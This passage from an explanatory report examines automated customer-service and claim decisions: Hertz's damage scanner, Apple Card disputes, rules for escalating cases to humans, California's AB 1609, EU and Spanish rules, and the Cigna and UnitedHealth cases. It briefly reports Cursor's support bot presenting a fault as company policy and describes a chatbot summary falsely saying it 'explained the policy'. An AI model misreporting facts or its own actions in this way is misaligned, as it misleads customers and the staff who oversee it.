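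Blumenthal (2025), a Democratic senator, sent Hertz ten questions and asked for written answers by 16 September. He wanted the accuracy rates of both the scanners and the employees, the minimum accuracy Hertz had been willing to accept, how it calculated fees, and when a customer could reach a person. He also asked how many claims customers had appealed, how many they had settled within the discount period, and how many involved cars on which an employee had seen no damage. These counts would be the most useful for judging whether customers were paying because the charges were right or because disputing them was hard.

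In April 2026 there was still no public breakdown of the scanner's false positives, according to Carscoops' *Hertz Says Its AI Catches Damages, JFK’s Grandson Says It’s Catching Renters*, which reasonably added that individual complaints don't prove a widespread pattern. That month Jack Schlossberg, a candidate for Congress, urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and to ensure an accessible way to dispute charges, according to Jack for New York's *Jack Schlossberg Says NYC Hertz Is Continuing to Scan Cars* (2026). The agency told The Dallas Express that it does not disclose whether investigations exist (*“Microscopic Damage” Or Microscopic Scam?*, 2026). The Autopian reported that a law firm began collecting complaints from Hertz customers in 2025, but this doesn't show how a court would rule.

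UVeye, the supplier, recommends more caution than Hertz used in its billing process. UVeye says its findings should assist a qualified technician, not replace one, according to Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI*, published in September 2026. The company claims 96% accuracy but did not explain in its announcement how it calculated the figure.

### The Apple Card disputes that went nowhere

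Some customers of the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs and managed through the iPhone's Wallet app, believed they had disputed a charge when the bank had never received the dispute. The cause was an ordinary form, not machine learning. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described the failure in two orders on 23 October 2024.

Apple Card customers who saw a wrong charge could tap "Report an Issue" and explain the problem in a message. In June 2020 Apple added a second form. If the customer did not complete it, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman Sachs, even if the first message already met the legal requirements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Apple failed to forward tens of thousands of disputes.

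This mattered because a valid written dispute gives a US cardholder legal protection. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount. A dispute that Apple never sent to Goldman did not trigger these protections. Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes it received. Customers waited a long time for refunds, and some had incorrect negative information added to their credit reports.

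The bureau ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty and Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers. These amounts cover both the lost disputes and a separate finding that the companies had misled customers about interest-free payment plans. Apple said it had worked with Goldman to fix the problems years earlier, and it strongly disagreed with the bureau's account of its conduct.

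### How many people give up

A second form may seem a small obstacle to somebody who wants their money back. Experiments suggest that small obstacles stop many people.

In 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published *Encouraging consumers to claim redress*, a trial with a firm that was offering compensation to nearly 200,000 customers. The firm randomly assigned customers to receive different versions of its letter. Only 1.5% replied to the original. A clearer letter with the main points at the top, combined with a reminder, raised the response to about 12%. The customers and the money on offer were the same, so a company that saw only the first figure could easily have concluded that few people wanted compensation. Even the better letters left most of the compensation unclaimed, though some customers may have thought the sum too small to bother with.

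People also fail to predict that they will give up. For their 2014 paper *Everyone Believes in Redemption*, the economists Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler offered participants $20 if they sent in a form. Participants estimated, on average, about an 80% chance that they would send it, but only about 30% did. Of the remedies the researchers tried, only making the procedure easier had a clear effect. A renter who decides to "sort it out next week", when the discount will already have expired, may be making the same mistake.

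Deliberate pressure also has a large effect. For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz told American adults they had been signed up for a paid identity-protection plan, which they could decline. When the screen offered a plain choice, 11.3% accepted. A second group saw an "accept" button marked as recommended, had to click "other options" to refuse, and had to give a reason for refusing, and 25.8% accepted. A third group also had to sit through further screens with countdown timers before they could refuse, and 41.9% accepted. Roughly a third of the people who would have refused the plain offer accepted when shown the most obstructive version.

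None of these experiments tested a damage bill, and people may fight harder over $440 than over $20. But the experiments show that a low dispute rate is poor evidence that a company's decisions are right, because customers may just find disputing them tiresome.

### What a better dispute screen would do

Hertz could have caught the conflict over the Rogers minivan by having an employee check each finding before the customer saw a bill. At three minutes each, checking 20,000 findings would take about 1,000 hours, a modest amount of work for a company that charged Patrick $125 to process a single claim. Rental operators in Southern California recommend such a check in Auto Rental News' *Finding A Middle Way On AI-Driven Rental Car Fees*. They also advise companies to ignore scratches under an inch and to charge only for the repair. Charging only for the repair would have cut Patrick's bill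 to $250, and a size limit slightly above an inch would have cancelled it.

If no employee has confirmed the damage, the first message should tell the customer so. It might read: "Our scanner flagged a possible dent, 1.2 inches wide, on the passenger door. The employee who inspected the car did not record any damage. You owe nothing unless a second employee confirms the dent." The customer should also get the repair estimate and all the pictures from before and after the rental, with a scale. They need the "before" pictures at pickup, while they can still point out a scratch that the scanner missed. Romjue (2026), in *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*, likewise advises operators to tell renters that the car will be scanned at pickup and return.

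The payment screen should have a "Dispute this charge" button the same size as the "pay" button. Pressing it should pause the discount deadline until an employee has replied, so that Patrick could dispute the charge without losing the discount. If staff need 10 days to answer, a seven-day discount should last for seven days after the answer. The chatbot can still collect details, but it needs a way to pass the case to an employee who can cancel the charge.

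Some renters who did cause damage will also press the button. Good evidence is the best protection against this. Eliron Ekstein, who runs the rival scanner company Ravin, told The Drive that people who damaged a car "will eventually admit it" if the company has evidence. Ekstein has a commercial interest in this claim, but companies can test it by counting how many customers drop a dispute after seeing the full pictures.

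To prevent a failure like the Apple Card's, the software should register a dispute on the customer's first message and immediately return a case number and a reply date. If staff need more information, they can ask for it while the case stays open. The company should also compare the number of people who start a dispute with the number of cases that reach the staff who decide them. If Apple had compared its count with the number of disputes that reached Goldman, it could have noticed the gap within days of adding the second form.

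## Passing a case from the machine to a person

A renter who presses a "Dispute this charge" button needs somebody at the company who can cancel the charge. For escalation to work, something has to trigger the handover, the customer has to get through the queue, the case history has to reach the person who answers, and that person has to be able to change the outcome. If each of these four things happens 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of the customers who need a decision from a person get one.

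### What triggers a handover

The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person. The request fails when the software recognises only certain words, hides the option behind a series of questions, or, like Hertz's chatbot, has nobody to pass the customer to. For some customers, the chatbot gives them a phone number, the phone menu sends them to the app, and the app opens the chatbot again. A company can break this loop by storing the request for a person on the customer's record, so that the next channel they try puts them straight into the queue.

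Many customers never ask for an employee because they believe what the software tells them. Cursor's customers had little reason to ask for one after the support bot told them the logouts were company policy. Companies therefore need triggers that pass a case to an employee even when the customer hasn't asked.

One reason to hand a case to a person is low confidence, meaning the software is likely to get the case wrong. Language models can be bad at estimating this likelihood, but ordinary software can check for simpler signs of trouble. Most failures in the tests by Li and colleagues began with a tool problem, so a rule that hands over the case after two failed lookups would catch some of them without relying on the model's estimate. The rule would miss cases where the agent changed the wrong record and reported success.

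Companies can also hand over cases to a person when the stakes are high, such as account closures, unpaid medical bills or any charge above a set amount. A set amount is a crude measure, because a $60 fee that is trivial to a bank can leave a customer without food money until payday. The software also has to detect what is at stake, which is hard when a customer writes "my card isn't working" and doesn't mention that she is at a hospital.

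When a customer contacts a company repeatedly about the same problem, the earlier answers probably failed. But many systems open a new case for each conversation and mark it as solved when the customer leaves. A customer who phones on Monday, uses the chat on Wednesday and emails on Friday about one problem then looks like three customers with one question each.

### When a person is worth the cost

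No large company can afford to give every case to an employee. A simple rule is to escalate when the chance that the software is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong outcome, exceeds the cost of a person. With p for the chance of error, C for the cost of a wrong outcome and H for the cost of a person handling the case, the company should escalate when:

p × C > H, or equivalently p > H / C

If a wrong outcome costs $200 and having a person handle the case costs $8, the software should pass a case to a person when the chance of error is above 4% (8 / 200). At 3%, the expected cost of an error is $6, so the software should keep the case. At 10%, it is $20, and the company saves $12 on average by paying for a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

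The 4% threshold holds only if the employee never makes mistakes. If staff get 3% of these cases wrong, each escalation costs $8 plus $6 in expected errors, and the threshold rises to 7%. If waiting in the queue costs the customer $10 in lost time, the threshold rises by another five percentage points. A company with slow or poorly trained staff should therefore escalate fewer cases, though improving the staff may be the better response.

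As with the threshold for blocking payments, the threshold for escalating a case depends on whose losses the company counts. If the company bears only $40 of the $200 cost of an error and the customer bears the rest, a company that counts only its own costs will escalate cases only when the chance of error is above 20%. It will leave a case with a 10% chance of error to the software, because its own expected loss is $4, less than the $8 a review costs. Over 1,000 such cases, the company saves $8,000 on staff and causes 100 errors that cost $20,000 in total, of which customers pay $16,000.

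When the stakes are high, the threshold is close to zero. If wrongly closing an account costs the customer $5,000, the company should escalate whenever the chance of error is above 0.16%, or one in 625. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below that, it would have to check nearly 1,900 closures and find no errors. Until it has done so, it is safer to send every proposed closure to a person.

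### When the model's confidence is wrong

The cost rule depends on a reliable estimate of p. A model is well calibrated if its estimates match actual outcomes. For example, among the cases where it estimates a 3% chance of error, it gets about 3% wrong.

Suppose the model estimates a 3% chance of error for each of 10,000 cases, when the true rate is 10%. The company leaves them all to the software and expects 300 errors, but gets 1,000. Those errors cost $200,000, whereas staff who made no errors would have cost $80,000. No alarm goes off, because the rule for passing cases to staff worked as written and only the estimate was wrong.

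A model can be well calibrated on average and still miss groups of customers whose cases should go to a person. Suppose the software gets 2% of cases wrong for most customers but 12% for the one in ten who has recently moved from abroad, making the overall error rate 3%. A model that estimates a 3% chance of error for every customer is perfectly calibrated overall, but the company escalates nobody, when it should send all the recent arrivals to a person. The company can find such groups by having staff check a random sample of the cases the software decided without escalating, then comparing error rates across different kinds of customer.

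Overconfidence is common and sometimes easy to correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the image and text classifiers of the time usually gave confidence scores that were too high. Rescaling the scores with a single number, chosen using examples the model had not trained on, removed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. That correction can stop working when customers or fraud methods change.

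The training that makes language models helpful in conversation can damage their calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers tracked its accuracy closely before this training and less closely afterwards. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly claimed to be 80% to 100% sure and were often overconfident. Current models are much more capable, but a company still has to use its own cases to measure how well its model is calibrated.

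The way developers score models may be part of the cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two models on a set of factual questions. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Ranking them by correct answers would put the older model first, although it would be far worse at deciding when to pass a case to an employee.

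Kalai and colleagues propose setting a penalty for wrong answers and telling the model what it is. In the $8 and $200 case, a correct answer would score one point, a wrong answer would lose 24 points and a handover would score zero. Answering would then raise the expected score only if the answer had more than a 96% chance of being right, which is the same threshold as the 4% rule.

Another line of research, learning to defer, also accounts for how well the person would do. A case that is hard for the software may also be hard for the employee, and then handing it over only adds $8 to the cost. David Madras and colleagues, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), trained models to hand over cases where the human decision-maker was likely to do better. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a related system on past breast-screening cases in the UK. Compared with the usual practice of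 having two readers check each case, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Jean Alves and colleagues, 2024) covers fraud cases, which are closer to a bank's problem. Its system assigned each case to the software or to one of nine simulated analysts, who had different skills and could review only a limited number of cases. This lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. Real analysts tire and change their habits, so a company should expect a smaller improvement. But the limit on each analyst's work is realistic, and the basic cost rule leaves it out. When the queue is full, a company needs to work out which cases would gain most from a person's review.

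### The queue, the case history and the authority to decide

A company can understate how long customers wait if it averages only the answered calls. Suppose 60 customers reach an employee after ten minutes, while 40 others call at a busier time and hang up after 25. The company would report a ten-minute wait, but the average customer waited 16 minutes and 40% never reached an employee. Urgent cases should also go first, so that someone stranded by a frozen card doesn't wait behind questions about reward points. A callback frees customers from waiting on hold, provided the company names a time and tries again if they miss the call.

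By the time an employee answers, the software should have sent them the conversation, the result of the identity check, the disputed decision and the data behind it, and every change or promise the chatbot made. Otherwise, the customer has to start again, and the employee has to rely on the customer's account of what the chatbot said.

Some companies have the language model summarize the case for the employee, which saves reading time but can pass on the model's earlier mistakes. If a chatbot has wrongly described a fault as company policy, it may write in its summary that it "explained the policy to the customer". Ordinary software can instead copy account changes directly from the database, and the employee's screen can show the customer's first message verbatim above the summary.

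A customer who reaches a well-informed employee may still not get a mistake corrected. Jake Moffatt reached an Air Canada employee who admitted the chatbot's mistake, but he still got no refund. At many companies, the first person to answer can explain a decision, apologise and open a ticket, but can't reverse anything. Elsewhere, an employee can release a blocked payment, but the model can give the customer's next attempt the same score and block it again. A useful override has to stop the model, or the rule that acts on its score, from treating that customer as suspicious.

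Companies have good reason to limit this power, because fraudsters also phone to ask for payments to be released, but the limits can be specific. A bank might let any trained employee release a payment of up to $500 after an identity check and require a second approval for larger amounts. If the employee who answers can't approve the amount, they should transfer the call to someone who can.

### What customers report

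Surveys show that many customers dislike automated service, but most of these surveys come from organisations with something to sell or a cause to promote. One appeared in a white paper by Ipsos, a market research company that advises businesses on customer service. *Customer service chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) reports that only 35% of respondents to the Ipsos survey found chatbots effective at solving their problems, 85% usually ended up needing a person, and 88% preferred a person.

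The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a finding by Data for Progress, a progressive polling and policy group, that 70% of Americans consider automated phone systems frustrating compared with live staff. It also cites a survey of 594 consumers by Callvu, Ori Faran's customer-service software company, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an AI assistant immediately.

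Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 60% worried AI would make it harder to reach a person. In a 2025 survey for Verizon Business, which sells call-centre services, 47% of consumers complained that they could not reach a live agent when they needed one. This was the most common frustration with automated service.

These survey answers are opinions and memories, and people remember bad calls better than routine ones. None of the surveys tracked how many customers needed a person and gave up. Companies could measure this by recording every request for a person and how it ended. The usual measure, the containment rate, doesn't show this because it counts customers who gave up as successes.

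In the Callvu survey, no more than 16% of respondents were willing to wait 11 minutes or longer for a person. If that is right, most people who say they prefer a human will abandon a 15-minute queue, at least when their problem is minor.

### California's AB 1609

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) sets a 15-minute limit on customer service handoffs from AI to a person. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

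The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States that provide goods and services to customers in California, defined as individuals whose account address is in the state. It applies to phone menus as well as chatbots, but not to free services, including free versions of paid services.

During its regular business hours, a covered company must let customers ask for a person, in ordinary words or through menu choices, on every platform where it offers customer service. It must then make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies may instead return the call within one business hour. After the customer reaches an agent, the company must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total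 time in holds and further queues under an hour.

The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A company that has no phone line on 1 January 2027 does not have to open one if customers can promptly reach an agent another way. A company that sells online and has a phone line must show the number clearly on its website.

The law also forbids companies from presenting a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that it is artificial, in the same medium as the conversation. A company large enough for the law to apply would probably have needed to give this notice for a chatbot like Cursor's "Sam".

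The law has several exemptions that matter for automated decisions. Hospitals don't have to comply for communications about care, billing or insurance. Credit bureaus, which hold many of the records that lenders' models use, are not covered. Phone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state's existing rules. Banks and insurers have no exemption of their own. The law also excuses a company that can't comply because of an emergency, which includes "information technology or telecommunications outages". It does not specify whose outage counts, so a company may be exempt when its own systems fail and most of its customers need a person.

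Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether each customer left waiting is a separate violation. For 1,000 such customers, the maximum would be nearly $10 million if a court counted them separately, but only $5,000, the cost of 625 handovers at $8 each, if it treated them as one initial violation.

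The bill began with much tighter limits. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) carries its successive versions, which show how the duty changed.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, good-faith effort, or a later appointment if the customer chooses | 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, good-faith effort |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
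| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Phone service | Required for companies that sell online | Not required | Not required |
| Process for complaints about not reaching a person | Required | Removed | Removed |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, only for a pattern or practice | $10,000 per violation | $5,000, then $10,000 |

The limit changed to 15 minutes on 14 April, two days before the first committee hearing. Amendments in June let companies offer an appointment instead of a connection within 15 minutes, and removed the Attorney General's power to write detailed rules. In August legislators restored an exemption for outages that the April version had dropped. The Assembly gave final approval on 31 August by 58 votes to 18.

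### The arguments for and against the law

The union that sponsored the bill, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, argued that chatbots trap customers in repetitive scripts and that customers who can't reach a person may see their health or jobs endangered. The union also wanted to protect customer-service workers from being replaced. Its members have a direct interest in companies needing more staff, but that doesn't make its complaint about repetitive scripts wrong. The bill's author promised customers access to people who could "understand their situation and help solve the problem" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026).

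The law only partly fulfills that promise. It defines an agent as any employee, contractor or representative who provides direct customer service or support, but doesn't specify what the agent must be able to decide. A company could probably meet the 15-minute limit by connecting customers to someone who reads the chatbot's answer aloud. If customers then need a supervisor, the company should limit their wait under the law but isn't required to transfer them.

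The bill's leading opponents pointed out the same gap in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of banks, insurers, technology firms and other industries. They asked whether any live representative satisfies the 15-minute limit or only one who can resolve the issue. They wanted certainty for companies because a qualified fraud specialist is harder to provide that quickly. The signed law still doesn't answer the question directly.

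More broadly, the coalition objected that fixed limits would make staff hurry, cause errors and weaken security checks. It also said companies need to put emergencies ahead of routine questions, and would otherwise have to staff for peak demand at all times. The last two points were stronger against the five-minute version than against the signed law, which lets a bank answer fraud calls first and give everyone else an appointment for the next business day. A company that uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance also meets the good-faith test, even if some customers wait longer.

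The concern about rushed calls is still plausible. The law limits waiting time but not the length of a call, so an understaffed company could cut calls short to keep the queue moving. The coalition gave no figures on how often this happens, which would depend on how many people a company hires.

The coalition also asked legislators to let a company's chatbot try to solve the problem before the right to a person applied, but the legislature left that choice to the customer. The proposal would have saved money on simple questions, which software answers quickly and at any hour. But the company's own system would have determined whether it had failed, and a chatbot that gave a wrong answer with high confidence would not have passed the customer to a person.

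The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the bill did not require companies to record or report response times, so prosecutors would have to rely on consumer complaints to prove repeated delays. The final law still requires no records, and it makes the problem worse by no longer requiring companies to run a process for complaints about not reaching a person. Prosecutors can demand call data during an investigation, but they first need a reason to open one.

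The Reason Foundation would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software. This is closer to what customers want, and it would leave room for chatbots that work well. But someone has to decide when a problem is solved, and if the company does, it can close a case when the customer stops replying. A workable standard would have to count customers who return with the same problem and include independent checks of a sample of closed cases.

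PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for companies that use the software, but it also means that Zendesk earns less from each one. Those companies should therefore decide for themselves what triggers a handover rather than accept the supplier's defaults.

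### The European Union and Spain

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which applies from 19 June 2026, gives consumers in the European Union a similar right, but only for financial services bought at a distance, such as online or by phone. News reports have overstated this right. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, told listeners of the Irish radio station Newstalk that "shoppers" would soon be able to speak to somebody by phone instead of using a chatbot.

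The confusion is understandable, because the same directive also creates a button for withdrawing from a contract, which does apply to distance contracts for other goods and services. The right to a person is part of a separate duty to explain "proposed financial services contracts" (Better Regulation, *Article 16d Adequate explanations*, 2023). For mortgages, investments and insurance, other EU rules on explanations apply instead.

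The directive also gives people more help before they sign a contract than after. A consumer considering a loan through a chatbot or automated adviser must always be able to reach a person, free of charge, during business hours. Once she has a contract, the directive's preamble provides for human help only in "justified cases" and "without undue burden for the trader", with major difficulties as a possible example. A customer whose bank has frozen her account can argue that she qualifies, but the directive sets no time limit for that help and doesn't require the person she reaches to have the power to unfreeze the account.

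Spain has gone further than California or the EU. Its Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) covers providers of water, energy, transport, post, telecoms and financial services. It also covers other companies or groups that sell mainly to consumers in Spain, if they have at least 250 staff, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex (2026).

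A company in Spain may not use automated systems as its only form of customer service. Its chatbots must let customers request a person at any point in the conversation, and the company must answer 95% of these requests "on average" in under three minutes. This could be a strict limit on each of those customers' waits, or a limit only on their average wait, which would allow half of them to wait four and a half minutes if the other half waited one.

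In Spain, a dissatisfied customer can also ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call. If the company can't transfer her within three minutes, it may contact her later that working day. California requires less, but neither specifies that the supervisor must be able to reverse the decision. Spain instead sets deadlines of 15 working days to resolve a complaint and five days to answer one about a wrong charge. The company must give the customer a case number or another way to identify the complaint, so she doesn't have to start again each time, and it must not end the call because the wait is long.

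Spain also deals with the missing records that worried the Reason Foundation. Companies must measure their service quality every year, hire an accredited auditor to check the figures and publish the results. The audit must confirm that each measurement is within 5% of the true value, and the company has the burden of proving it complied.

The one large exception to these duties is for financial firms, which follow their own sector's rules first. The law exempts them from its requirements on measurement, audits and penalties, and leaves supervision to the financial regulators. For example, a Spanish electricity company will have to publish how quickly it connects customers to a person, but this law doesn't require that of a bank that blocks a customer's card.

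## Human reviewers who approve what the system recommends

Many companies have an employee approve an automated decision before it takes effect. Many US states, for example, require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This review protects patients only if the doctor sometimes disagrees with the software. To do that, the doctor needs time, access to the evidence and an employer that doesn't punish disagreement.

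Even reviewers who have all of these tend to accept a machine's recommendation when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Someone who has watched the software get 50 cases right has good reason to expect the next to be right too, and so looks less carefully at the one that is wrong.

### Cigna's PxDx

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay because it did not consider the test "medically necessary". A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that the Cigna doctor had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month.

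Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company kept a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it accepted for each. Software compared the codes on a claim with the list. Cigna could pay automatically if they matched, and otherwise the software put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to reject. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these batches without opening patient files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

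According to internal records, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors.

More time alone would not have helped the reviewing doctors much. A doctor who sees only the codes can confirm that they don't match, which the software has already done. Any good reason for the test is in the patient's file. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have documented. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found, seven months after the blood was drawn, that the test was necessary,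 and Cigna paid.

Former executives said a traditional review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without one. In 2014 the company estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, five minutes with the patient's file costs $12.50, less than a tenth of that saving. Cigna could probably have afforded a short check by a doctor, at least where it already had the records.

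### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It told Healthcare Finance News that PxDx uses simple sorting technology to match codes, with no algorithms, AI or machine learning, and that the claims it declines are less than 1% of the company's total. *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, published by InsuranceNewsNet, quotes a statement in which Cigna described PxDx as a "simple process" that speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. Cigna added that nobody is denied care because the review comes after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is rejected.

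Faster payment benefits doctors whose codes match. Calling PxDx a fixed rule rather than AI is also reasonable, but a fixed rule can replace a doctor's judgement just as completely as a machine-learning model can. The 1% figure doesn't show how many rejections were correct, and it can also cover a lot of people. At the pace of those two months, Cigna, which had about 18 million members, would have rejected 1.8 million claims a year.

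Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the federal court dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

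By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask for class-action status. The court had not yet ruled on whether the reviews were lawful, and the parties in a similar Connecticut case were still gathering evidence.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

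Performance targets can discourage staff from disagreeing with software, even when the staff have met the patient. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for people on Medicare Advantage plans. Its staff enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into a tool called nH Predict. The tool finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

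Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, NaviHealth's tool estimated that she would need a stay of 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A NaviHealth doctor had cited the estimate when concluding that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

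At NaviHealth, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, collect the records and can extend a patient's cover, but only doctors can refuse it. This safeguard is weaker than it looks. Internal documents the reporters obtained show that coordinators had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the tool's estimates in 2022 and within 1% in 2023.

A coordinator with 20 patients, each estimated to stay 17 days, has a total of 340 days. The 1% target leaves her 3.4 spare days across all 20 patients. If one patient needs four days more than estimated, she misses the target unless another goes home early.

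Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Another coordinator's list grew from 27 patients to 40 in one week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour per patient for all records, meetings and calls.

UnitedHealth denied that it gives employees incentives to use the tool to refuse care. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, relied on company-wide data, and was not applied by managers to individual patients. The documents show that the target existed. It is less certain how hard managers pressed staff to meet it, because the evidence for that comes from interviews with three former employees.

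### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's estimates. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate, because most refusals that patients appealed were reversed.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, concern UnitedHealth's promise in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court will therefore have to determine who made the decisions, but not whether the patients needed more treatment.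 The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) puts NaviHealth's staff at about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 doctors. It says the coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage.

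Even if this account is complete and the tool doesn't decide whether cover ends, it still influences when someone reviews a patient's cover. A patient with a 15-day estimate may face her first review earlier than one with a 30-day estimate, and every review is another chance for a mistaken refusal.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota settled a dispute over which documents UnitedHealth had to give the plaintiffs. The court's *Order* (2026) divided the documents as follows.

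| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies and training for nursing-home claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where NaviHealth does not use the tool |
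| Pay, performance and disciplinary records of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay | Disciplinary records of other NaviHealth employees |
| Projected savings on this care from buying NaviHealth | UnitedHealth's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Government investigations into its use of nH Predict or AI for these claims | Internal investigations into its other algorithms |

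UnitedHealth must also name the members of its AI Review Board and hand over their work on nH Predict. The plaintiffs can use these documents to find out what managers told employees to do with the estimates, but without the data and code they will find it hard to test how often the estimates were too short. That limit is reasonable in a dispute about who made the decisions, but the public may not learn from the case how accurate the tool is.

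The magistrate judge left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, which the parties will argue later. The order does cite a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it handed review of that care to a new company, NaviHealth, and began using the tool in 2019. Because both changes happened at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to either one alone.

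The trial is at least a year away. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. On 1 September the magistrate judge moved one of the earlier deadlines and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

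### Experiments on human oversight

Cigna's doctors had almost no time, and NaviHealth's coordinators had a target to meet. Researchers have tested how reviewers behave without these pressures.

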